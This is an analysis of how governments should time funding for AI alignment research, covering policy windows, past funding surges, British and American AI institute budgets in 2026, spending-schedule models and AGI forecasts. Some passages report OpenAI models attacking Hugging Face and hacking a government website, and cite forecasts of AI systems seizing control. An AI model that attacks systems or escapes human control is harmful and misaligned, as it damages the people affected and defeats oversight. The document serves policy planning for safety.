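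A government's chance of keeping its money can change the decision. In the example of the two research directions, running a trial of each and choosing later beats funding both now only if the ministry has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of keeping its money for two years. At the rate from the three American reserves, the chance is 94 per cent, and the trials yield 8.5 units of value, against 6 for funding both now. At NSF's 2026 rate, the chance is 64 per cent, and the trials yield only 0.1 units more than funding both now, which is far too little to rely on. An American agency facing the 2026 rate would do better to commit the later money at the start, through signed agreements with a second stage that depends on the trial results, and to leave as little of it uncommitted as it can.

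## Judging whether political support will last

Politics will mostly determine whether the next few years look more like 2026 or like the decade after 2004. A ministry that passes up £10 million this year because it hopes for £30 million in 2029 is forecasting how voters and politicians will behave. Two theories from American political science can help with that forecast, but not with its timing.

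### Policy windows and the attention cycle

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon carried out 247 interviews with people in and around the US government to find out how a subject gets onto its agenda. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three processes that run more or less independently. People notice a problem, often because of a disaster. Specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anybody wants them. Politics changes through elections, new ministers or a shift in the public mood. A policy window is the limited period when the three come together and an advocate can attach a finished proposal to a current problem. It closes when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, when the people in office change, or when nobody has a workable proposal in time.

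On this account, an AI accident leads to alignment funding only if somebody already has a costed alignment programme and a minister would gain from adopting it. Otherwise the money goes to whatever else is ready, such as cyber-defence. Critics complain that the theory is hard to test because anyone can find a policy window once a law has passed, but it still works well as a checklist.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs divided public attention to a problem into five stages. First, experts worry about the problem while the public ignores it. Second, a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that the problem can be solved quickly. Third, people learn what a solution would cost them. Interest then declines, and finally the subject settles into a long period of occasional attention. Downs added that the agencies set up during the alarm usually survive,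 so the problem gets more effort than it did before the public noticed it.

Downs expected this pattern when a problem hurts only a minority, its causes benefit many people, and it stops being exciting. AI accidents have so far met the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because every few months a new model does something the last one couldn't. Attention to AI may therefore last longer than attention to most subjects, although much of it could move to jobs or data centres.

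### Take the money now, or prepare for more

Advocates of taking the money now start from Downs's argument that public attention to a problem tends to fade. Support exists today, but a recession or a war could end it. An institute founded now will acquire staff, grantees, partner agencies and foreign counterparts, all of whom will object if a later government tries to close it. A reserve has no such defenders, which is one reason legislatures find reserves easy to cut.

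Those who would rather prepare than spend now expect political support to grow. They think that as AI systems become more capable, their accidents will probably become more serious and frighten more politicians. If a bad accident in 2028 makes £500 million available, the £10 million a ministry fought for in 2026 will look trivial. The ministry would have done better to design programmes that could grow tenfold, find people to run them, and save its political capital for the larger request.

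Those who favor spending now and those who favor holding funds disagree about whether political attention to AI will fade or keep growing, and about who would get the money after an accident. Even an enormous increase in funding would do little for alignment researchers if governments spent it all on incident response.

### Whether early safety work reduces later support

A less intuitive argument for holding funds back is that safety effort works like a thermostat. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, and they respond with more safety work. Visible failures then become rarer, and awareness and effort fall again. A funder who pays for research that prevents small failures may therefore only replace work that those failures would have led others to fund. The research could even do harm if it removes warnings that would have persuaded governments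 to act, while leaving the more serious danger in place.

A related argument is that companies already pay for safety work that protects their brands and keeps them out of court. If public money pays for the same work, they may spend the savings on making AI more capable.

Both arguments have large exceptions. Theoretical work on future systems, or on ways to verify an international treaty, does not reduce embarrassing failures in today's models. Research that exposes failures can increase awareness. The thermostat also stops working once an unrestrained AI system could seize control, because a failure would then be a catastrophe instead of a warning. Safeguards have to be ready before that point, and nobody knows exactly when it will come.

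For a small public programme, the effect is probably tiny. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance this year of an accident that would bring in £100 million for alignment. If a £10 million programme reduces that chance by one percentage point, it costs the field £1 million in expected funding. It would have to reduce the chance by ten points to cancel out its own budget, which grants of that size are unlikely to do beside the companies' own safety work. Allowing preventable accidents in order to win an argument would also hurt people who never agreed to it. The argument is a fair reason to favour neglected research and publish failures, but a poor one for delaying funding.

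### What happened after three earlier shocks

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Within eleven months Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly $1 billion for student loans, fellowships and science teaching. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million in a single year. NASA and the education act both built on earlier preparation. NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff, and members of Congress had been seeking federal aid for education for years.

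After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress quickly increased spending on biodefence. Biodefence research at NIH kept its funding for at least a decade, while grants to help states and hospitals prepare for emergencies gradually shrank. The state grants had defenders in every congressional district, so having defenders does not by itself explain the difference. It probably helped that NIH could use the same laboratories and researchers to study influenza or Ebola, whereas the value of preparedness is hard to see in years without an emergency.

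The US spent far more after Covid-19 arrived in 2020, mostly on the emergency itself. In September 2021 the Biden administration published a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics, and the next year it asked Congress for $88 billion. Congress provided neither sum. By then vaccines were widely available and voters were tired of hearing about pandemics. Yet the regular budget of BARDA, the federal agency that develops medical countermeasures, rose by about 80 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Some capacity in Britain also took years to appear. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* lists the opening of a Moderna vaccine factory at Harwell among the achievements of the year to July 2026.

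The table's figures are approximate and not adjusted for inflation. Those for the Technology Modernization Fund, the federal fund for computer upgrades, come from MeriTalk's reporting.

| Programme | Before | At its height | Later | Later as share of height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $40m (1958) | $495m (1968) | $400m (1969) | 81% |
| NASA and its predecessor | $0.1bn (1958) | $5.9bn (1966) | $3.0bn (1974) | 51% |
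| NIH biodefence research | $50m (2001) | over $1.5bn (2003) | over $1.5bn (2012) | about 100% |
| Emergency grants to states | under $70m (2001) | $940m (2002) | $675m (2020) | 72% |
| Hospital preparedness | none (2001) | $515m (2003) | $276m (2020) | 54% |
| BARDA, with emergency vaccine money in 2020 | $0.56bn (2019) | $18bn (2020) | $1.0bn (2024) | 6% |
| Technology Modernization Fund | $25m (2020) | $1bn (2021) | $5m (2026) | 0.5% |

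Six of the seven programmes ended up with more money than before the surge, as Downs would have predicted. The median programme kept 54 per cent of its highest budget, and less after inflation. A ministry that receives a sudden increase could reasonably plan on keeping about half of its peak budget. But the programmes are all American and well known, and the periods differ. NSF's cut, for instance, comes only a year after its peak, and its budget had recovered by 1971, before adjusting for inflation.

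The timing only partly supports the case for preparing in advance. Five of the seven budgets peaked within about two years of the 2001 attacks or the start of the pandemic, which left little time to design a programme from scratch. Funding grew much more slowly after Sputnik, with NASA's budget peaking after nine years and NSF's after eleven. In all three periods, though, most of the money went to organisations or proposals that already existed. That is a reason both to have plans ready and to build organisations now that a government could expand later.

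### Britain since 2023

Britain's institute began in a window that closely fits Kingdon's description. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and within months prominent researchers were warning that AI could cause human extinction. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had proposed in 2021 that governments build teams to measure AI systems. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted Britain to lead on the subject. The government announced £100 million for a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November.

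Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. A few weeks later, it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the previous government had announced without setting the money aside. The institute was a smaller project, and it probably survived because it already had staff and a budget.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists the new priorities as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and Startups Magazine reported a new team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Five months later the Institute launched the Alignment Project, although its new name had given reason to expect less money for alignment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called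 for similar funding a week earlier. Kyle presented the project as protection for the British public, which broadly fitted the Institute's new emphasis.

The next big increase in funding followed a run of accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September the public learned that another OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On October 12 Britain announced that it would prepare for serious incidents with autonomous AI, as WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported. The funding increase came twelve days later.

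HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out these sums for AI security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that finds software vulnerabilities
- £60 million for a national cyber-defence programme

The Institute's share is 29 per cent. The extra £120 million equals two years of the flat budget DSIT had planned for it. The Treasury did not give a period for the spending, but if the Institute spends the money evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. The Budget also contained £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The £40 million is about one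 and a half times everything the Alignment Project has raised, including private money.

Accidents brought more money within about three months of the Hugging Face disclosure, and a good part of it went to the Institute, which was founded in calmer times. But the Treasury says the Institute's £120 million will pay for testing, research and technical standards, and does not mention alignment. If the Institute wants to spend some of it on a second alignment round, it will have to make the case now, before other teams commit the money.

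### The American centre and the push for a law

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has many political supporters but very little money. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Jay Obernolte thinks the centre has kept many of the same functions throughout, and considers it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should establish the centre in law.

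Some of the centre's supporters worry about what the other party might do with it. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, proposed a budget of $50–100 million a year for the centre, which then had only 20 to 30 staff. He also wants a law to protect its present mission from future administrations, which might add diversity programmes. Democrats have more reason to worry about the present administration. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

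The Hugging Face attack seemed like an ideal time to increase the centre's funding. Obernolte cited the attack at a hearing the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and Kratsios said the centre could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The centre had received $10 million in each of the previous three fiscal years, and more than four months later it still had no increase. The House proposal for 2027 would cut $160 million from its parent agency, NIST (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science*, 2026). A stopgap law keeps federal agencies at their current funding levels until December 11 (ExecutiveGov, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*).

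The bills have also moved slowly. A Senate committee approved a version in 2024, but it never became law, and four senators from both parties reintroduced it in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In the House, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached a floor vote by September, although Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on January 3 has to start again. The centre's sponsors have also tied it to the much harder question of whether to override some state AI laws, which the draft described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* would do.

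Even if the bill passes, it would protect the centre less than its supporters hope. In 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness by statute, and in 2025 the new administration left it almost without staff. A statute also fixes a mission, and this draft lists guidelines, standards, evaluations and monitoring of AI progress, but no alignment grants programme. Another bill would have the National Security Agency review powerful models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If Congress prefers that approach, the centre may lose its best argument for a larger budget.

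### What the 2026 midterms changed

In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a network's exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. In the same network's poll, two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

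Campaign spending is weaker evidence of public opinion. Public First, which favours stricter regulation and has Anthropic among its backers, spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of those were in safe seats. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that 21 of the successful local measures against data centres were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

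None of these votes was about research grants. A voter who wants a data centre kept out of town may have no opinion on alignment, and a new regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate as well as the president's signature. Research funding has an easier route, because Congress has to pass spending bills every year and can add a small sum to one of them. Zoe Lofgren, who expects to lead the House Science Committee, has said she would have supported $100 million a year for the centre. But her committee must also deal with the administration's wider science cuts, and FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) quotes her saying that it has "a lot to cover". The election has probably made a larger American budget more likely in 2027, but it has done less to make it likely that the money will go to alignment.

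### Telling whether a window is opening or closing

| What to watch | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | The finance ministry gives a sum, a purpose and the years | Ministers announce the same money again |
| Supporters | Several parties ask for a costed plan | The original minister leaves and nobody takes over |
| Response to accidents | Legislators ask which research could have prevented them | They fund only investigation and repair |
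| The responsible office | It fills senior posts and publishes results | It goes months with an acting head and stops publishing |
| Costs | Opponents argue about the details | Voters or companies start to complain about the price of safety |

These signs suggest that Britain has a political opening to fund alignment research, but a narrow one. The American situation is harder to judge because members of both parties want to fund an office that has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

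A ministry can also estimate how long it has to act by counting mentions of AI accidents in parliamentary debates. Suppose mentions rise from 20 a month to 100 after an accident, then fall to 60 three months later. Half of the extra attention has gone, so its half-life is three months. If the ministry takes nine months after the accident to write a programme, at that rate only an eighth of the extra attention will remain when it asks for money. If it already had a costed plan, it could ask within weeks. Keeping the plan up to date might take one official a few weeks a year, which is little work even if no accident happens.

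### How hasty spending damages later support

While political support lasts, a ministry is tempted to spend before it has good projects. The best-known warning is Solyndra, a solar company that received a $535 million federal loan guarantee in 2009, when the US was trying to revive its economy quickly. It went bankrupt two years later. The loan programme's total losses were small, and interest from other borrowers later covered them, but Solyndra gave opponents a memorable example. The programme made hardly any new loans for about a decade, although one of its main legal powers had also expired in 2011.

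Alignment research is more likely to lose political support than solar power was, because outsiders can't easily tell a useful result from a useless one. If a £50 million institute has nothing to show at the next Spending Review, a Treasury official can reasonably conclude that the field has enough money. Failed £500,000 projects do much less damage, especially if the ministry said at the start that it expected perhaps a third of them to fail. A ministry with more money than good proposals should therefore tell its finance ministry and ask to spend the surplus more slowly, even though it may lose some of that money.

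## Calculating a spending schedule

A ministry can use a short formula to combine rough estimates of what it would gain by waiting and how likely its funds are to still be available later. The result is the break-even multiplier, which the ministry can compare with the expected gain.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a ministry can spend £1 million on alignment now or hold it for three years. It needs four estimates:

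- *q* is the chance that the arrival date comes before the three years are up.
- *s* is the chance that the held money is still available for alignment research.
- *r* is what each held pound has grown to after inflation, so 1 means no growth.
- *g* is the later research gained from each unit paid for now, mostly through the people it trains.

Money spent now buys one unit of research at once. If the arrival date is still ahead after three years, it also yields *g* units later, so its expected value is 1 + (1 − *q*)*g*. Held money is worth something only if the arrival date is still ahead and the money has survived. Each pound has then become *r* pounds, and each of those buys *m* times as much research as it would today. The expected value of held money is therefore (1 − *q*)*srm*. Setting the two values equal gives:

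break-even *m* = (1 + (1 − *q*)*g*) ÷ ((1 − *q*)*sr*)

With *q* = 0.3, *s* = 0.7, *r* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which might describe an ordinary government department, the multiplier is 1.35 ÷ 0.49, or about 2.8. An endowment that nobody can raid and that earns almost 5 per cent a year has *s* = 1 and *r* = 1.15, which gives a multiplier of about 1.7. These inputs are illustrative, but both cases assume that AI and the field develop in the same way, so the whole gap comes from who controls the money.

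The gap is large enough to reverse a decision. If AI work makes up half of a project's cost, cheaper AI can at most double the research the money buys, which justifies waiting for the endowment but not for the department. The department would gain by waiting only if AI work made up more than about 64 per cent of the project's cost at today's prices, compared with 40 per cent for the endowment.

The table changes one of the department's inputs at a time:

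| Input | Starting value | Lower value → multiplier | Higher value → multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival, *q* | 0.3 | 0.1 → 2.3 | 0.5 → 3.6 |
| Survival of the money, *s* | 0.7 | 0.5 → 3.9 | 0.9 → 2.1 |
| Growth of the money, *r* | 1 | 0.94 → 2.9 | 1.15 → 2.4 |
| Later research gained, *g* | 0.5 | 0 → 2.0 | 1 → 3.5 |

Over such a short wait, investment growth is the least important factor. The figure of 0.94 is for a reserve that earns nothing while prices rise by 2 per cent a year. Survival matters at least as much as the arrival date, although people who argue about timing focus far more on the latter.

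The multiplier also differs between kinds of spending in the same ministry. Paying for supervisors might have a *g* of 1, so holding that money makes sense only if later money will be at least 3.5 times as productive. Testing today's models without training anyone has a *g* of zero. The formula overvalues these tests because it counts a present result at full value however late AI arrives. If half of the results are obsolete after three years, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The multiplier then falls to 1.3, and a modest improvement in tools is enough to justify waiting.

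One easy mistake with this formula is to measure *q* over too short a period. If grants made three years from now take another two years to produce results, *q* has to be the chance of arrival within five years, not three. Another is to count the same benefit twice. A ministry may expect later money to be more productive because the field will have more supervisors by then. If those supervisors will exist only because the ministry pays to train them now, the benefit belongs in *g*, and the ministry won't get it by holding its money.

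### Why it usually pays to spread the money

The formula treats every pound as equally useful, so it always favours spending everything or holding everything. In practice a funder makes its best grants first and the next ones are worse. Suppose that four times the budget buys only twice as much research in a given period, which means that research rises with the square root of spending. The best share to spend now, with the department's inputs, then changes gradually:

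| Productivity of later money, *m* | Share to spend now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 2.8 | 50% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 6 | 17% |

At *m* = 2, well below the break-even point, the department still does best to hold about a third of its money. With a budget of £12 million, that split produces 24 per cent more expected research than spending everything at once. At the break-even multiplier, the best plan is to spend half now and hold half, and a ministry whose estimate of *m* is close to that point gives up little expected research if the estimate is somewhat wrong.

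This argument for a reserve assumes that the ministry will have no other alignment money in three years. If it expects another £12 million from its ordinary budget by then, the reserve would pay only for grants that the ordinary budget had left unfunded. In that case, at *m* = 2, the ministry should hold nothing in reserve. A government that renews its alignment budget every year already spreads its spending over time, so it needs a reserve less than a foundation with a single pot of money does.

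### Cook and Corlouer's model

The most detailed published attempt at a full schedule is by Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They imagined one philanthropic funder who controls all the money for reducing the risk from AGI and wants the best chance that its arrival goes well. Each year the funder spends *x* on research and *y* on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Three quantities change as a result:

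| Quantity | Change per year | Central guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Money, *M* | iM − x − y | *M* starts at $4 billion; growth *i* falls from 20% to 8.5% |
| Research, *R* | x^η · R^α − λR | η = 0.3, α = 0, λ = 0.03 |
| Influence, *N* | y^η · N^α · c − λN | η = 0.2, α = 0.3, λ = 0.25; *c* falls over time |

The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish. At 0.3, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 per cent more new research. The exponent α describes whether having more of something makes it easier to gain more, as when advisers who are already trusted gain further trust more easily. The loss rate λ is how quickly research becomes irrelevant and influence fades. At 0.25, a funder loses half of its influence in under three years. The factor *c* is the influence that each dollar buys, which falls as other groups compete for the attention of AI developers.

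Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, *P*:

P = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets how much research matters compared with influence, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1, enough of one can fully replace the other. At very negative values, the scarcer of the two limits the overall result. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3 because they thought the problem is mainly technical but nobody can solve it without influencing developers.

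The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(P − P₀)))

Each extra unit of preparation helps very little at the bottom of the curve, a lot near *P₀*, and little at the top. The constant *k* sets the curve's steepness. The funder then multiplies the chance of success in each year by the chance that AGI arrives that year, discounts the result by 2 per cent a year for other catastrophes, and adds up the results for all years.

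The best schedule is the one with the highest total. On that schedule, the last dollar raises the total by the same amount whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it. If one use raised the total more, the funder could do better by moving money to it. Cook and Corlouer searched for the best schedules numerically, but their method isn't guaranteed to find them.

Their average annual spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital, were roughly as follows. The last row shows ranges because their article gives different figures in different places.

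| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Actual spending at the time was at most about 3 per cent a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend faster. The improvement over spending a constant 4 per cent a year ranged from 39 per cent, with medium difficulty and early arrival, to under 2 per cent, with high difficulty and late arrival.

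The S-shaped curve explains why difficulty has opposite effects in different columns. A funder who expects AGI soon and thinks the problem is hard has to spend quickly to get near the steep part of the curve. With decades available, the same funder can save until there is enough money to reach it. Saving can even make sense for a funder who expects AGI soon, if money can only make a difference when AGI arrives late. Cook and Corlouer found this only in rare cases, where the present chance of success was very low, large gains were achievable within a few decades and the discount rate was low. Poor near-term prospects alone are therefore not enough to justify a reserve.

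### Saving for a final surge

A funder might also keep money for the last months before AGI. Cook and Corlouer allowed for a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and starts spending part of the remaining money at a steady rate until then. Spending 10 per cent of the money over six months raised the value of the whole plan by 36 per cent, and spending 20 per cent over a year raised it by 56 per cent.

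The possibility of an alarm raised the best rate of earlier spending too, although it sounds like a reason to save. Judging by the inputs, this is because Cook and Corlouer expected money to buy very little research in a crisis. Doubling the money would speed up the work by less than 4 per cent, while doubling the research already done would speed it up by 23 per cent. The surge therefore depends mostly on earlier preparation. Their main results leave out the alarm, and a real warning would probably not be so exact.

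A second version of the model replaces money with capacity, such as skills, people and trust, which a team can build up or use up on immediately useful work. The best plan initially used up at most about 3 per cent of capacity a year with a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 per cent with a median of 2030. So even a funder who should spend money quickly may need to spend most of it on building capacity.

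Cook estimated the model's 40 or so inputs, and reported spending as little as five minutes on some. Cook later ran the model with random values for nearly all of them. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. These rates are much lower than most in the table, although they also assume a fire alarm. They came from few samples, but a schedule that does fairly well under many assumptions is more useful to a budget holder than one that is optimal only if a single set of guesses is right.

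### Why Dickens's model favoured more saving

Dickens had built a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and nobody knows how much research is necessary. If too little has been done when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder can enjoy the remaining money.

When the median arrival date was 2050, the best plan never spent more than about 3 per cent of capital a year. With a median ten years away, it spent 5 per cent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent after that. With a median a century away, it spent nothing for the first fifty years. In both models, earlier arrival led to faster spending, but with a median roughly a decade away, Cook and Corlouer's rates were five to seven times as high.

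Two assumptions probably explain most of the difference. In Dickens's model, money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a funder who waits can catch up later by spending more. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets much less from spending a large sum at once, and so has to start early. Dickens's funder also values whatever money is left after AGI arrives. In an earlier draft that gave this money no value, the best plan was to spend far more each decade, and sometimes everything.

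Cook and Corlouer are much closer to the evidence on the first point, because supervisors take years to train. The second depends on who is setting the schedule. An alignment programme would see money left over after the arrival date as a failure, but a finance ministry can spend it on hospitals, so two officials in the same government could reasonably want different schedules.

In a reply to a reader, Dickens also modelled the resource as people instead of money. With a 20 per cent return on building capacity and a median AGI arrival date of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing except build capacity until 2050. Dickens was unsure whether the model was correct, but the result shows that a high assumed growth rate can strongly favour preparation, even when there is an even chance that AGI will arrive before any direct work begins.

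### What has dated and what does not fit a government

The percentages from both models are too outdated to use today. Cook and Corlouer estimated total capital for all the causes these donors support at $32.3 billion, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of publication. Without his fortune, their starting growth rate of 20 per cent would have been closer to 6 or 7 per cent. A lower growth rate reduced the best spending rate in their model, probably because a funder who expects less money later has more reason to save.

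The arrival dates are even more outdated. In 2022, a median of 2030 was eight years away and was treated as short. Several prominent people now expect arrival before 2034, which is eight years from now. If the median were two or three years away, the best spending rates would probably be even higher, up to the point where the field could no longer use the money. The model also assumes that alignment research and AI capabilities are independent. AI agents now do some alignment research more cheaply than people, which makes money spent later more productive than the model assumes.

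Other assumptions never fitted a government:

- The funder owns its capital and nobody can take it. A department could imitate the risk by lowering the growth rate, but a reserve that loses between 3 and 20 per cent a year would then have negative growth, where Cook and Corlouer assumed at least 8.5 per cent.
- About half of the spending buys influence over AI developers. A government can influence developers through law, and it does not have to buy access. Setting γ to 1 removes influence from the model, and a ministry that wants to use it should start there.
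- The arrival date doesn't depend on what the funder does. This is nearly true of a small foundation, but a government that regulates AI could delay arrival, which would make both training and reserves more valuable.
- A fire alarm releases money at once. A legislature that passes its budget months late could easily miss a six-month warning unless it had already approved the money.
- One funder controls everything, whereas a ministry has to consider what other funders will do.

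The percentages can also mislead when applied to a four-year settlement, which earns no interest and expires at the end. A department that spends it evenly uses 25 per cent in the first year, a third of what is left in the second and half of the rest in the third. That is already fast by Cook and Corlouer's standard. Their advice to spend more quickly was for foundations with large untouched endowments, so it doesn't justify spending a budget of this kind faster.

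### What forecasters expected in late 2026

A ministry needs a probability for the arrival date to use any of these methods. Published forecasts changed quickly in 2026, and they are for different events.

In September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was still comfortable with a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg expects full AGI, which could also invent scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

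Demis Hassabis, who founded the company with Legg, uses a stricter definition of AGI. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes him as requiring every human cognitive ability, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity. In January 2026, Hassabis expected this in five to ten years. His forecast was around 2030 in May and 2028 or 2029 by October. He acknowledged that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments take the subject seriously (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, expects no AGI this decade.

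Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has made forecasts closer to what a ministry needs. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he described a high risk that within three years AI systems will take control and nobody will be able to stop them. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast as they could. He has no quantitative model and calls any such number a subjective opinion. In September he had given a 4 per cent chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

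The fastest change came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers during 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

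Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence is too weak to expect AI to improve itself soon by many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he put the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. This is a serious objection to forecasts that extend benchmark trends, but a less serious one to METR's estimate, which drew on Anthropic's own research.

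| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI does most people's ordinary cognitive tasks | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has every human cognitive ability | 2028 or 2029 |
| Christiano | Catastrophic loss of control | 15% within three years (September) |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |
| AI Futures Project | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
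| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median 2040 |

The one-in-three figure comes from Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a week after the first lecture.

None of these forecasts matches the arrival date exactly. Legg's event probably comes too early, because alignment research could still help for some time after AI can do ordinary office work. Christiano's 15 per cent is too low to use as *q*, since it leaves out futures in which very capable AI arrives and people keep control of it, even though alignment work would be too late to help in those futures as well. The forecast of AI able to overthrow a government is the closest match, but it assumes that nobody slows down, so a ministry should reduce it by the chance that somebody will.

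### Planning for several arrival dates

Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, argues against settling such disagreement by picking the most convincing forecaster. Informed people have disagreed for years, so anyone confident in a narrow range of dates has to assume that equally informed people are wrong. Individual forecasters' estimates are also broader than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2030, but he gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival within a year and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

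Ord forecasts when we will have AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

Ord argues that governments should prepare more for early arrival than they do now. They shouldn't respond to uncertainty by assuming whichever date suits them, and they can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only the crudest responses will be left. But Ord also suggests that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord gives about a one in five chance of arrival within five years, so a five-year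 project keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. If the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, Ord guesses that it would remain the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival.

Ord wrote eight months before METR's estimate, which should raise the probability of early arrival, so one in five may now be too low. A broad range is still justified, however. A group of specialists gave less than a 4 per cent chance to something that happened within three months, which is a good reason to distrust narrow forecasts in either direction. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects much earlier dates than Ord, reaches a similar conclusion about planning in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

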